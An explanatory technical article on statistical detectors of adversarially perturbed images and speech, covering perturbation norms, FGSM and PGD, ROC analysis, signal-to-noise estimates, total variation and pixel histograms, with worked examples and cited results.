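# Simple statistical detectors of adversarially perturbed images and audio

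## What a perturbation is and what a detector measures

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes and adds to an image or a recording so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but an image classifier (a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes) puts it in the wrong class. Altered speech sounds the same, but a transcription system outputs a sentence that nobody spoke. Some researchers try to build models that are harder to fool, while others try to catch the altered inputs before anyone acts on the model's output. Simple statistical detectors take the second approach. They compute one or a few numbers from the input, such as its noise level or how much neighbouring pixels differ, and flag the input when a number is unusual.

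### Images and recordings as numbers

A greyscale image is a grid of integers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), one per pixel. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Three image collections recur in the experiments. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, which experimenters often shrink to 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 integers for a colour photograph. Many papers divide every value by 255, so values run from 0 to 1 and a step of one grey level is about 0.004.

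A digital recording is a sequence of integers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a common speech format with 16,000 values a second, each a 16-bit integer between roughly −32,768 and 32,768. Here, an "audio sample" is one of these integers, while a "clean sample" is a whole image or recording that no attacker has changed, even if it is noisy or compressed.

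Subtracting the original from the altered version, value by value, leaves the perturbation. An attacker with no limits could simply replace one picture with another, so researchers impose a perturbation budget, written ε. They measure the size of a change in three main ways:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel or audio sample. It is the usual choice, and ε refers to it unless a paper names another norm.
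- The L2 norm is the square root of the total squared change, so it grows with both the number of altered values and the size of each alteration.
- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ at all, whatever the amount.

The choice of norm greatly affects what a detector has to find. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) measured several attacks on an ImageNet classifier in all three norms. One L∞ attack altered 99.4% of the pixels by no more than about 0.008, or two grey levels, which leaves a faint grain over the whole picture. An L0 attack altered only 0.3% of the pixels but moved some of them by about 0.9, most of the way from black to white, which leaves scattered specks.

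For sound, Carlini and Wagner kept the L∞ norm and expressed it in decibels relative to the recording, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the perturbation's peak divided by the recording's peak. They attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, using 100 recordings with ten target phrases each, and obtained the exact target phrase every time. The mean perturbation was −31 dB, so its peak was about 3% of the recording's peak. They compare this difference to the one between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognition, gives perturbation limits in raw integers. It reports that earlier attacks allowed changes of 100 to 400, and that a listener notices the distortion fairly easily at 500.

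### How attackers compute the change

Most attacks on images use the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would increase the model's error, and how fast the error would rise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, moving every pixel up or down by ε, whichever increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and pulling back any pixel that has moved beyond a set limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points within that limit and argued that no other attack using only gradients was likely to do much better.

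The extra steps allow a fainter perturbation. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, FGSM fooled the classifier on 85% of images with changes of up to 0.016. An iterative attack, equivalent to PGD without the random start, fooled it on 92% with changes of up to half that size. FGSM is therefore easier to detect, at least for a detector that depends on the size of the change.

Changing pixels by two grey levels can overturn a classification. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. This shift grows with n even though ε stays the same, so in a large photograph many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same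 strength mostly fails to do this, because its changes go against the weights as often as with them and cancel on average.

An adversarial perturbation can therefore be as weak as ordinary noise and still be closely matched to one model's weights. A detector that does not use the model cannot check that match directly, so it works only if the perturbation also has some side effect on the pixels or the waveform.

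### Scores, thresholds and errors

A simple detector uses a statistic to turn each input into a single number, called the score, and flags the input if the score lies beyond a threshold. It can err by missing a perturbed sample or by flagging a clean one. The true positive rate is the share of perturbed samples it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags.

The table below gives invented scores for ten clean and ten perturbed images, with each column sorted in ascending order. The third column shows the number of clean scores below the perturbed score in the same row.

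| Clean score | Perturbed score | Clean scores below the perturbed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 2.9 | 7 |
| 1.6 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 9 |
| 2.2 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 2.3 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 2.7 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 3.0 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 3.6 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 4.4 | 6.5 | 10 |

With the threshold at 4.5, the detector flags five perturbed images and no clean ones, for a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 0%. Lowering the threshold to 3.2 raises the true positive rate to 80%, but the detector now also flags two clean images (with scores of 3.6 and 4.4), so the false positive rate rises to 20%. At 2.0, it flags every perturbed image and six of the ten clean ones. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

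The area under that curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Pairing each of the 10 perturbed images with each of the 10 clean ones gives 100 pairs. The third column adds up to 87, so the perturbed image scores higher in 87 pairs and the AUROC is 87%. A statistic that carries no information about the attack would give 50%. An AUROC well below 50% is also useful, because it means the attack lowers the statistic and the detector should flag low scores instead of high ones.

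AUROC is convenient for comparing statistics because it does not depend on any one threshold, but for the same reason it can make a detector look better than it is in use. The invented detector above has an AUROC of 87%, yet it catches only half of the attacks if its threshold is set to allow no false alarms on the ten clean images. Most inputs to a working system are clean, so the left-hand end of the curve, where false positives are few, matters most in practice. Xu and colleagues therefore chose their threshold from clean images alone, aiming to flag at most 5% of them.

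### Measuring the input or the model's response

An input statistic is a number that the detector computes from the image or waveform without running the model under attack. A response statistic describes how the model's output behaves, for instance when someone filters the input or adds noise to it.

Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing uses a response statistic, running the classifier on the input and again on a simplified ("squeezed") copy. One squeezer rounds each colour value to fewer levels, say 32 instead of 256. Another replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, and a third averages similar patches from a wider area. These operations should hardly change the classifier's answer on a clean image, but they may destroy the delicate pattern that produced the wrong answer on a perturbed one.

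The score is the total absolute difference between the two sets of class probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 2. If the classifier gives 90% cat and 10% dog for the original, and 20% cat and 80% dog for the squeezed copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. With several squeezers, the detector keeps the largest score. The threshold for ImageNet was about 1.21, so this image would count as perturbed.

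Against attackers who did not know about the defence, the best combinations of squeezers gave these results in 2017:

| Images | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 95.7% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 94.2% |

The true positive rates cover only perturbed images that fooled the classifier, and they are averages over very uneven results. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught every example from one sophisticated L2 attack but only 21% of those from FGSM, the crudest attack in the set. On ImageNet it caught 43% of the FGSM examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM makes larger changes than their squeezers can undo. If they are right, an input statistic that measures noise might do better on the attacks that feature squeezing often misses, because a larger perturbation adds more noise.

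*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) still lists comparing predictions across altered copies of an input among the main families of detectors, but warns that many of them remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) separates "statistical" detectors from those that test the consistency of predictions, but a statistical detector can still need the model. Some early ones looked for shifts in the activations of a network's hidden layers, which cannot be measured from the image alone.

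Input statistics have three practical advantages. First, they take little computation. A noise estimate needs only a little arithmetic on the pixels, whereas the ImageNet version of feature squeezing runs the classifier four times per image (once on the original and once on each of three squeezed copies). Second, they need no access to the model, so one detector can screen inputs for several models, including a commercial one whose internals are secret. Third, a person can inspect them. If a high noise level triggered the alarm, an analyst can look at the image and see whether it is just a grainy night photograph.

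*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines many such numbers in a small classifier. It uses 51 features of an image, most of them describing its frequencies, brightness gradients, edges and texture. The classifiers tested have between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters, compared with about a million in a typical deep-network detector. Accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% when training and testing used the same attack, and 86.2% to 99.6% when the attacks differed. The lower end of the second range suggests that some of what the classifiers learned was specific to the attack used in training. Needing little computation also helps an aware attacker, who knows which detector is in use and can compute the same statistic while preparing the perturbation.

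### The premise and a doubt about it

All input statistics depend on the premise that changes that come from a model's gradient differ measurably from the variation that natural scenes, voices, cameras, microphones and compression produce. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) proposed this hypothesis and tested it on sets of images using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two collections of data. The test distinguished perturbed sets from clean ones with confidence, even when the sets were small.

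Other researchers then found that tests of this type could fail to detect the difference. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced the failures to three faults in how people had applied the test: the function that measured similarity between images was too simple, nobody had tuned the test for sensitivity, and the calculation ignored possible dependence among the perturbed samples. With these faults corrected, the test detected the attacks, so the two kinds of data do come from different distributions. However, the corrected test used a similarity function that contains a deep network, so it is not a simple statistic. *USAD* (2026) still treats detection as a comparison between a clean reference distribution and the distribution of incoming queries.

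None of this settles the case of a single image, a complaint Xu and colleagues made about the 2017 test. They also argued that because adversarial perturbations are imperceptible by nature, using sample statistics to separate them from legitimate inputs "seems unlikely to be effective", and that the published results for such methods were worse than those of other detectors. However, the results they cited came from the set-based test and from a method that reads a network's hidden layers, so they are weak evidence about noise levels or pixel differences.

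Perturbations that people can't see can still be detectable, because a computer can measure changes that the eye misses. Steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, relies on this. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) used a linear filter like those in early steganalysis and reliably detected PGD perturbations on MNIST at several attack settings. But MNIST is an easy test, because nearly all its pixels are plain black or white and almost any added noise stands out.

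Perturbations are hard to detect in ordinary photographs because clean images differ so much from one another. A picture of gravel has far more fine grain than a picture of a clear sky, and the gap between them can easily exceed what a perturbation of two grey levels adds to either. Detection therefore depends on how far the attack moves the score compared with how widely clean scores are spread. If the clean scores in the table above had run from 1 to 20 instead of from 1.1 to 4.4, the same perturbed scores would have fallen in the middle of the clean range.

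## Signal-to-noise ratio, with and without the clean original

Noise level is the most obvious thing to measure in an input that an attacker may have perturbed. The standard engineering measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the strength of a signal with the strength of the unwanted noise added to it, so a high SNR means little noise. SNR is expressed in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude and 6 dB is roughly a factor of two.

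### Decibels for images

Call the clean image x and the perturbation δ. To get the root mean square (RMS) of either, square every value, average the squares and take the square root. Then

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(RMS of x ÷ RMS of δ)

Image researchers more often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the largest possible pixel value in place of the picture's own strength:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ RMS of δ)

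SNR measures a perturbation relative to the picture's own RMS, which makes dark and bright pictures comparable. A perturbation with an RMS of 8 grey levels has an SNR of 24.1 dB in a picture whose RMS is 128, and 18.1 dB in a darker one whose RMS is 64. The PSNR is 30.1 dB in both.

If the attacker moves every pixel by the full budget, the RMS of δ equals ε, so ε alone determines the PSNR. It is about 30.1 dB for ε = 8 grey levels, 36.1 dB for 4, 42.1 dB for 2 and 48.1 dB for 1. Actual attacks have somewhat higher PSNRs because some pixels move by less than the full budget. Nakajima, Maeda and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples*, attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, at a budget of 2 grey levels. The average PSNR was 44.6 dB for PGD (an RMS change of about 1.5 grey levels) and 43.3 dB for the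 attack with the lowest average (about 1.7 grey levels).

Researchers disagree about the PSNR above which a change is invisible. Nakajima and colleagues use a threshold of 40 dB, taken from earlier work, while Kwon and Baek (2026), in *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, use 30 dB. A uniform change of 8 grey levels counts as invisible under the 30 dB threshold but not under the 40 dB one. PSNR also averages over all pixels, so it can hide large local changes. Kwon and Baek perturbed photographs from which software reconstructs a three-dimensional scene, and reported 36.35 dB and 37.12 dB for two scenes. However, the largest change per image averaged about 48 grey levels, three times the limit of 16 they had set for the attack.

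### Decibels for recordings

The SNR formula is the same for sound. *SirenAttack* (2019), which describes an attack on speech and sound recognition, writes it as 10 × log₁₀ of a ratio of powers, which is equivalent because power is the square of the RMS. The paper also cites a rule from the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry that the SNR must be at least 20 dB for noise to be imperceptible, which means the noise's RMS is at most a tenth of the signal's.

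A single average over a whole recording lets loud passages offset noise in the pauses, where a listener would notice it most. Segmental SNR avoids this by computing the ratio for each short stretch of sound and averaging the decibel values. *Dompteur* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognition, uses it to judge how noticeable an attack is, though only as an approximation of the noise people perceive.

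Carlini and Wagner measured relative peak loudness, the ratio in decibels of the perturbation's peak to the recording's. It is negative for a quiet perturbation, but reversing its sign does not give the SNR. If a recording has a peak of 10,000 and an RMS of 1,000, and the attacker moves every audio sample up or down by 282, the relative peak loudness is −31 dB, the average that Carlini and Wagner reported, but the SNR is only 11 dB. The SNR is lower than 31 dB because speech is far below its peak most of the time, while the perturbation is present throughout.

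Attacks on speech recognition vary widely in strength. In *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023) recorded the SNR at which their defence first caught each of four attacks. It ranged from 7.38 dB for commands hidden in songs to 40.97 dB for an attack that uses a model of human hearing to place its changes where people cannot hear them. Relative to the recording, the strongest perturbation had nearly 50 times the amplitude of the weakest. The defence looks for series of similar recordings arriving one after another and does not use SNR, because Guo and colleagues consider it difficult to tell from a single input whether it is adversarial.

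### The missing original

All these formulas contain δ, the difference between the altered input and its clean original. An experimenter has both files, but a detector has only the file it receives. If it also had the original, it could subtract one from the other and would need no statistic. The decibel figures in papers therefore describe attacks, and a detector in use cannot compute them. They also don't measure the noise that was already in the clean file. For example, a perturbation at 48 dB may be added to an image with camera noise at 42 dB, in which case the perturbation is weaker than the noise.

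The signal-to-noise ratio can be misleading even when the experimenter has the clean original. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked a network that sorts music into ten genres. The network reads a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy each frequency has at each moment, so attacks designed for images work on it directly. The researchers perturbed the spectrograms with FGSM and an iterative attack (PGD without the random start), then converted them back into sound.

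A spectrogram does not record phase, meaning the point that each wave has reached in its cycle, and the conversion back into sound needs it. For ordinary spectrograms, Koerich and colleagues saved the original phase and put it back. For mel spectrograms, which group frequencies roughly as the ear does, they had to estimate the phase with an algorithm, and this added a great deal of noise. The mean SNRs were as follows:

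| Conversion back to sound | No attack | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spectrogram, original phase | over 90 dB | 14.62 dB | 20.19 dB |
| Mel spectrogram, estimated phase | 8.71 dB | 42.69 dB | 44.21 dB |

The signal-to-noise ratios for mel spectrograms are far higher with an attack than without one because the columns use different references. The "no attack" column compares the converted sound with the original recording, so the conversion noise lowers the ratio. The attack columns compare the perturbation with sound that has already been converted, so the same noise counts as part of the signal. Going by the averages, the conversion noise had about 50 times the amplitude of the FGSM perturbation. Koerich and colleagues call their mel figures "quite misleading" because the noise masks the perturbation.

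*MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) uses a converted recording as the reference, so that the artefacts of conversion appear in both recordings and the SNR reflects only the perturbation. This is suitable for comparing attacks, but the resulting SNR does not indicate how the file sounds next to the original.

The 20 dB rule also did poorly in a small listening test by Koerich and colleagues, with four people and a pair of desktop speakers. Listeners on average noticed a difference in every pair of clean and attacked recordings, mostly a faint background noise. Koerich and colleagues had cited *SirenAttack* for the claim that noise is imperceptible at 20 dB or more. *SirenAttack* gives a weaker rule, that imperceptible noise needs at least 20 dB, so some noise above 20 dB may still be audible.

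### Estimating the noise in an image

A detector has to replace the SNR with a blind estimate, an estimate of the noise made without the clean original. Blind estimates rely on an assumption about clean images, usually that they are smooth over very short distances while noise is not. One standard method for images has three steps.

1. Apply a high-pass filter, which removes smooth content and keeps rapid changes. A simple one divides the image into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and computes w = (a − b − c + d) ÷ 2 for each block. In a flat area w is zero. It is also zero where brightness rises steadily in any direction, because the rise cancels out. If each pixel carries independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the noise in w has a standard deviation of σ too.
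2. Take the absolute value of every w and find the median.
3. Divide the median by 0.6745. Half of all values drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, so this converts the median into a standard deviation.

The median keeps edges from dominating the result. Suppose nine blocks have absolute values of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 40, the last because it lies across an object's outline. The median is 1.5, so the estimated noise is 1.5 ÷ 0.6745, or about 2.2 grey levels. The RMS of the same values is 13.4, almost entirely because of that one edge.

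deepinv, an open-source library for reconstructing images, attributes the estimator to Donoho and Johnstone and applies it to wavelet coefficients, the output of a somewhat more elaborate filter. Lecture slides, Institut Mines-Telecom's *Wavelet denoising* (2018), state the assumptions: the finest coefficients contain nothing but noise, and the noise is Gaussian, centred on zero and independent from one coefficient to the next. When the assumptions roughly hold, the method is accurate. scikit-image's *Wavelet denoising*, a worked example from another open-source library, starts from a photograph with pixel values between 0 and 1 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.12. The blind estimate in scikit-image is 0.117. It is slightly low because the program cuts off values that the noise has pushed below 0 or above 1.

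But 0.12 is about 31 grey levels, far more noise than most attackers add. According to deepinv, the estimator gives an upper bound and may overestimate the noise when it is weak compared with the signal, as it is in an attacked photograph. Grass, hair and gravel produce large values of w in most blocks, so texture raises even the median.

### How far a perturbation moves the estimate

When noise sources are independent, the squares of their levels add. If a photograph has natural noise of 2 grey levels and an attacker moves each pixel up or down by 8 at random, the total noise is √(2² + 8²), or about 8.2. If the attacker moves each pixel by 1 instead, the total is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. The table shows the noise level an ideal estimator would give and the PSNR calculated from it.

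| Change to every pixel | PSNR against the original | Estimated noise | PSNR from the estimate | AUROC over ten photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no limit | 2.0 | 42.1 dB | – |
| ±1 | 48.1 dB | 2.2 | 41.1 dB | 56% |
| ±2 | 42.1 dB | 2.8 | 39.1 dB | 65.5% |
| ±4 | 36.1 dB | 4.5 | 35.1 dB | 90.5% |
| ±8 | 30.1 dB | 8.2 | 29.8 dB | 100% |

The two PSNR columns nearly agree for large perturbations, because almost all the noise comes from the attacker. They differ for small ones, where the estimate made without the clean original mainly measures camera noise.

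The last column is calculated for ten invented photographs with natural noise of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 5 grey levels. A change of ±8 makes every photograph noisier than the noisiest clean one. The order hardly changes at ±1, so a threshold on the noise level would do little better than chance. Noise commonly varies this much between photographs. A sensor that receives a quarter of the light has about twice as much random noise relative to the picture, because light arrives as separate photons whose number varies by chance. Dimming the room can therefore raise a photograph's noise from 2 grey levels to 4, while the ±1 perturbation raises it only to 2.2. Compression also shifts the noise estimate, and the effect depends on how strong the compression is.

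Actual estimators add errors of their own. With the 2 × 2 filter, random changes of ±8 do not produce a bell-shaped distribution of w, because four equal steps can only combine to 0, ±8 or ±16 before the natural noise blurs them. As a result, the median method would give about 9.9 instead of 8.2, an overestimate that helps the detector. The estimate is too low if neighbouring pixels change together, because the filter then cancels the perturbation along with the rest of the smooth content. This could happen in an actual attack, where the signs come from a model's gradient and may not be independent.

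### Estimating the noise in speech

A program can estimate the noise power in a speech recording by measuring the power during pauses, then compare it with the power of the rest of the recording. This assumes that the program can find the pauses and that the noise is equally strong during pauses and speech.

Kim and Stern's waveform amplitude distribution analysis (WADA-SNR), from 2008, does without pauses and uses the distribution of the audio samples' sizes. Clean speech has a great many samples close to zero and a few very large ones. Added noise barely changes the large samples but lifts the small ones away from zero. The method works like this:

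1. Take the absolute value |z| of every audio sample.
2. Compute G = ln(mean of |z|) − mean of ln|z|, where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Find the SNR that corresponds to G in a table calculated in advance.

The mean depends mostly on the large samples, while the mean of the logarithms depends heavily on the small ones. Four samples with sizes 1, 1, 10 and 100 have a G of about 1.61. If noise raises the two quiet samples to 5, G falls to 0.87. Turning up the volume doesn't change G, because it adds the same amount to both terms.

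The table assumes that the sizes of clean speech samples follow a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves, with its shape parameter fixed at 0.4, and that the noise is Gaussian and unrelated to the speech. Under these assumptions, G is about 1.65 for speech with no noise and 0.41 for noise with no speech, and a mixture falls in between. Background music breaks the noise assumption because it is not Gaussian. Replacing pauses with digital silence breaks the speech assumption because the samples there are exactly zero and have no logarithm.

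Clean recordings vary in how noisy they are, which would limit a detector even if it could estimate SNR perfectly. A call from a café is noisier than a studio recording with a faint perturbation, so a detector that flags low SNR would flag the call first. In an extreme case, the mel recordings of Koerich and colleagues, the conversion noise had roughly 37% of the music's RMS amplitude and the FGSM perturbation less than 1%. When the two are added in squares, the total is still roughly 37%, so no blind estimate of the overall noise could distinguish recordings with the attack from those without it.

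### Noise as the detecting score

Few published experiments appear to use a plain noise estimate, an SNR or a similar quantity as the detecting score. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) comes closest. Its score T is the gradient energy of a greyscale image (the sum of the squared local changes in brightness) divided by its pixel energy (the sum of the squared pixel values). This gradient is unrelated to the model's gradient. In a clean image most of the gradient energy lies along edges, whereas FGSM and PGD spread it over the whole image. Corbino calculates the brightness changes with "mimetic" operators, formulas that are as accurate at the border of the image as in the middle.

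He tested the score on one image, a standard photograph of peppers, 227 × 227 pixels in size. At a budget of 16 grey levels, FGSM made the classifier SqueezeNet see a doormat, and PGD with 20 steps made it see a maraca. As a control, he added a smooth wave pattern with the same largest change. With the simplest version of the operators, the scores were:

| Image | T | Compared with clean |
|---|---|---|
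| Clean | 0.0229 | 1 |
| FGSM | 0.0937 | 4.09 times |
| PGD | 0.0445 | 1.94 times |
| Smooth control | 0.0228 | 0.99 times |

More elaborate operators widened the gaps to 5.05 times for FGSM and 2.23 times for PGD. The control confirms that T responds to rapid variation rather than to the size of a change. PGD raised the score less than FGSM did, although it fooled the classifier more thoroughly, making it give the wrong answer with almost complete confidence.

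Corbino proposes setting the threshold from the scores of a collection of clean images, but a test on one photograph cannot show how widely those scores vary. A clean picture with twice as much fine texture, relative to its brightness, as the peppers photograph would score about the same as the PGD image. The perturbation budget was also large. For noise unrelated to the picture, the added gradient energy grows with the square of ε. If that holds here, the PGD score would be about 1.24 times the clean one at 8 grey levels and 1.06 times at 4.

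Total variation is an older measure of the same kind. In its simplest form, it adds up the absolute differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, gives a general version that takes a norm of the difference between each pair of adjacent rows and each pair of adjacent columns, then sums these norms over the colour channels. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) describes total variation as the amount of fine-scale variation in an image and uses it to remove perturbations. The method selects random pixels and builds a new image that fits them and has low total variation.

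Unlike the median, total variation counts edges in full, which is a weakness in a noise measure. A row of pixels with values 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 has a total variation of 40, all from one edge. Changing the pixels by +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1 raises the total variation to 44.

In *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain* (2021), Gao, Yu and colleagues measured average total variation on four image datasets under five attacks, including FGSM and PGD. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

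| Images | Clean | Lowest of the five attacks | Highest of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 101 | 201 | 217 |
| CIFAR-10 | 342 | 375 | 483 |
| CIFAR-100 | 333 | 372 | 463 |
| ImageNet | 13,390 | 14,465 | 17,307 |

On MNIST every attack roughly doubled the average, as expected for digits on a plain background. On ImageNet the rise was 8% to 29%. The iterative attack without a random start gave the smallest rise on all four collections. An 8% rise can be detected in the average of a large batch, but two clean photographs can easily differ by more. These differences led Gao, Yu and colleagues to train a neural network on maps of local noise, made with filters that predict a pixel from its neighbours.

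A detector can get around the variety of clean images by comparing parts of the same image. *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023) does this for adversarial patches, where the attacker repaints only a small region. The method divides each colour channel into equal blocks, computes the total variation of each block, and treats blocks with unusually high values as the likely location of the patch. Grain alone does not trigger a detection, because it raises the total variation of every block. For the same reason, the comparison is of little use against FGSM or PGD, which spread their changes over the whole image.

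## Histograms of pixel values and leading digits

A histogram counts how many pixels have each value and ignores their positions, unlike noise estimates and total variation, which compare each pixel with its neighbours. Shuffling the pixels therefore leaves the histogram unchanged. A greyscale image's histogram has 256 bars, one per grey level, and dividing each count by the total number of pixels gives shares that add up to 1.

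Entropy condenses a histogram into one number, measured in bits. If p(v) is the share of pixels with value v, then

H = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v)

where the sum runs over all the values that occur. A blank page has an entropy of 0. An image with equal numbers of black and white pixels has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that uses all 256 grey levels equally often has the maximum of 8 bits.

### Comparing two histograms

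A detector can also compare the whole histogram p with a reference histogram q, which may come from clean images or from theory. Four measures are common:

- Overlap adds up the smaller of the two bars at every value, Σ min(p, q). It is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms that share no values.
- The chi-square distance is Σ (p − q)² ÷ q. Dividing by q gives more weight to changes in bars that are small in the reference.
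- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ p × ln(p ÷ q). It is 0 for identical histograms, and swapping p and q generally changes the result.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares running totals. It adds up the bars of each histogram from left to right and takes the largest gap between the two totals.

The measures can disagree. In the invented example below, two histograms differ from the reference by 0.05 at every bar, but in different patterns.

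| | Reference | Alternating change | Shift to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Bar 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Bar 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Bar 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chi-square | 0 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| KL | 0 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| KS | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Overlap and chi-square are the same in both cases, and KL is almost the same. KS is twice as large for the shift because small changes in the same direction accumulate in the running total, while alternating changes cancel. KL and chi-square both divide by zero if a value occurs in the image but never in the reference, so programs usually add a small amount to every bar first.

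### Why a small change hardly shows in a photograph

Suppose an attacker moves every pixel up or down by ε at random. A pixel that ends at value v must have started at v − ε and moved up, or started at v + ε and moved down. Half of the pixels at each starting value move in the required direction, so if h(v) is the height of the original bar, the new height is on average

h′(v) = ½ × [h(v − ε) + h(v + ε)]

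Each bar of the histogram becomes the average of the bars ε to its left and right, which changes the histogram only where it curves. Bars of 1,000, 1,040 and 1,080 pixels at the values 96, 100 and 104 rise in a straight line, so with ε = 4 the new bar at 100 is (1,000 + 1,080) ÷ 2 = 1,040, the same as before. If the middle bar had been 1,050, it would have lost 10 pixels.

Random changes of ±8 grey levels barely alter a wide, smooth histogram. If a photograph's histogram is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the changes raise the standard deviation to √(50² + 8²), or about 50.6. The old and new histograms overlap by about 99.4%, and the entropy rises from 7.69 to 7.71 bits. In a 224 × 224 image, the tallest bar contains about 400 pixels and loses about 5, while chance alone would make a bar of that size vary by about 20 if the pixels were independent. The same attack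 would have a larger effect on the noise estimate, raising it from 2 grey levels to more than 8 in a photograph with little noise of its own.

The formula assumes that the direction of each change is independent of the pixel's value, which may not hold for the signs of a model's gradient. PGD also changes some pixels by amounts between −ε and +ε, so each new bar is an average over more of the old ones. For a smooth histogram, this makes the effect even smaller.

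Stretching a photograph's contrast by a quarter leaves about every fifth grey level in its histogram empty. An adversarial perturbation can fill those gaps, but so can resizing the edited photograph.

Another exception is at the ends of the scale, because pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 255. Suppose a dark photograph has 100 pixels at each of the lowest grey levels. After changes of ±8, half of the pixels that started between 0 and 8 end up at 0, so the bar at 0 grows from 100 to 450 pixels. The bars from 1 to 7 fall to 50 each, because no pixels can reach them from below. An underexposed clean photograph can have a similar pile-up at black, so this alone is weak evidence of an attack.

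### Handwritten digits and the use of entropy

The histogram of a handwritten MNIST digit is far from smooth, because most of the pixels are black or white. Take a simplified digit with 80% black pixels and 20% white ones. Changes of ±8 leave 40% of the pixels at 0 and move 40% to 8, while the white pixels split equally between 247 and 255. This adds two bars to the histogram, reduces its overlap with the original to 50%, and raises its entropy from 0.72 to 1.72 bits. Changes of ±1 would give the same overlap and entropy. Actual MNIST digits have some grey pixels along their edges, but their backgrounds are plain enough that the effect is still large. Paper grain in a scanned digit would have a similar effect, so a detector tuned to clean MNIST images could flag ordinary scans.

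Attackers also need larger changes on digits than on photographs. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, give an example in which fooling a classifier on a digit took a perturbation at least 50 times as strong as on a colour photograph. They used entropy to handle this difference, not as a score for detecting attacks. Much like feature squeezing, their detector compares the classifier's responses to the original image and a cleaned copy, but it flags the image whenever the two get different classes instead of applying a threshold to the classifier's probabilities.

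The cleaning starts with the same kind of rounding as in feature squeezing, with one value for each of a few equal intervals of the grey scale. Early tests with FGSM showed why a fixed number of intervals would not do. With two intervals the detector worked well on digits, but more than 40% of the photographs it flagged were clean. Six intervals gave the best results on photographs but caught only 7% of the perturbed digits. Liang and colleagues therefore let the entropy of each image choose the setting, averaging the three colour channels for a colour image:

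| Entropy | Intervals | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| below 4 bits | 2 | no |
| 4 to 5 bits | 4 | no |
| above 5 bits | 6 | yes |

Smoothing replaces a pixel with the average of the pixels in a cross-shaped area around it. For each pixel, the program then keeps either the smoothed value or the unsmoothed interval value, whichever is closer to the original. This limits the blurring.

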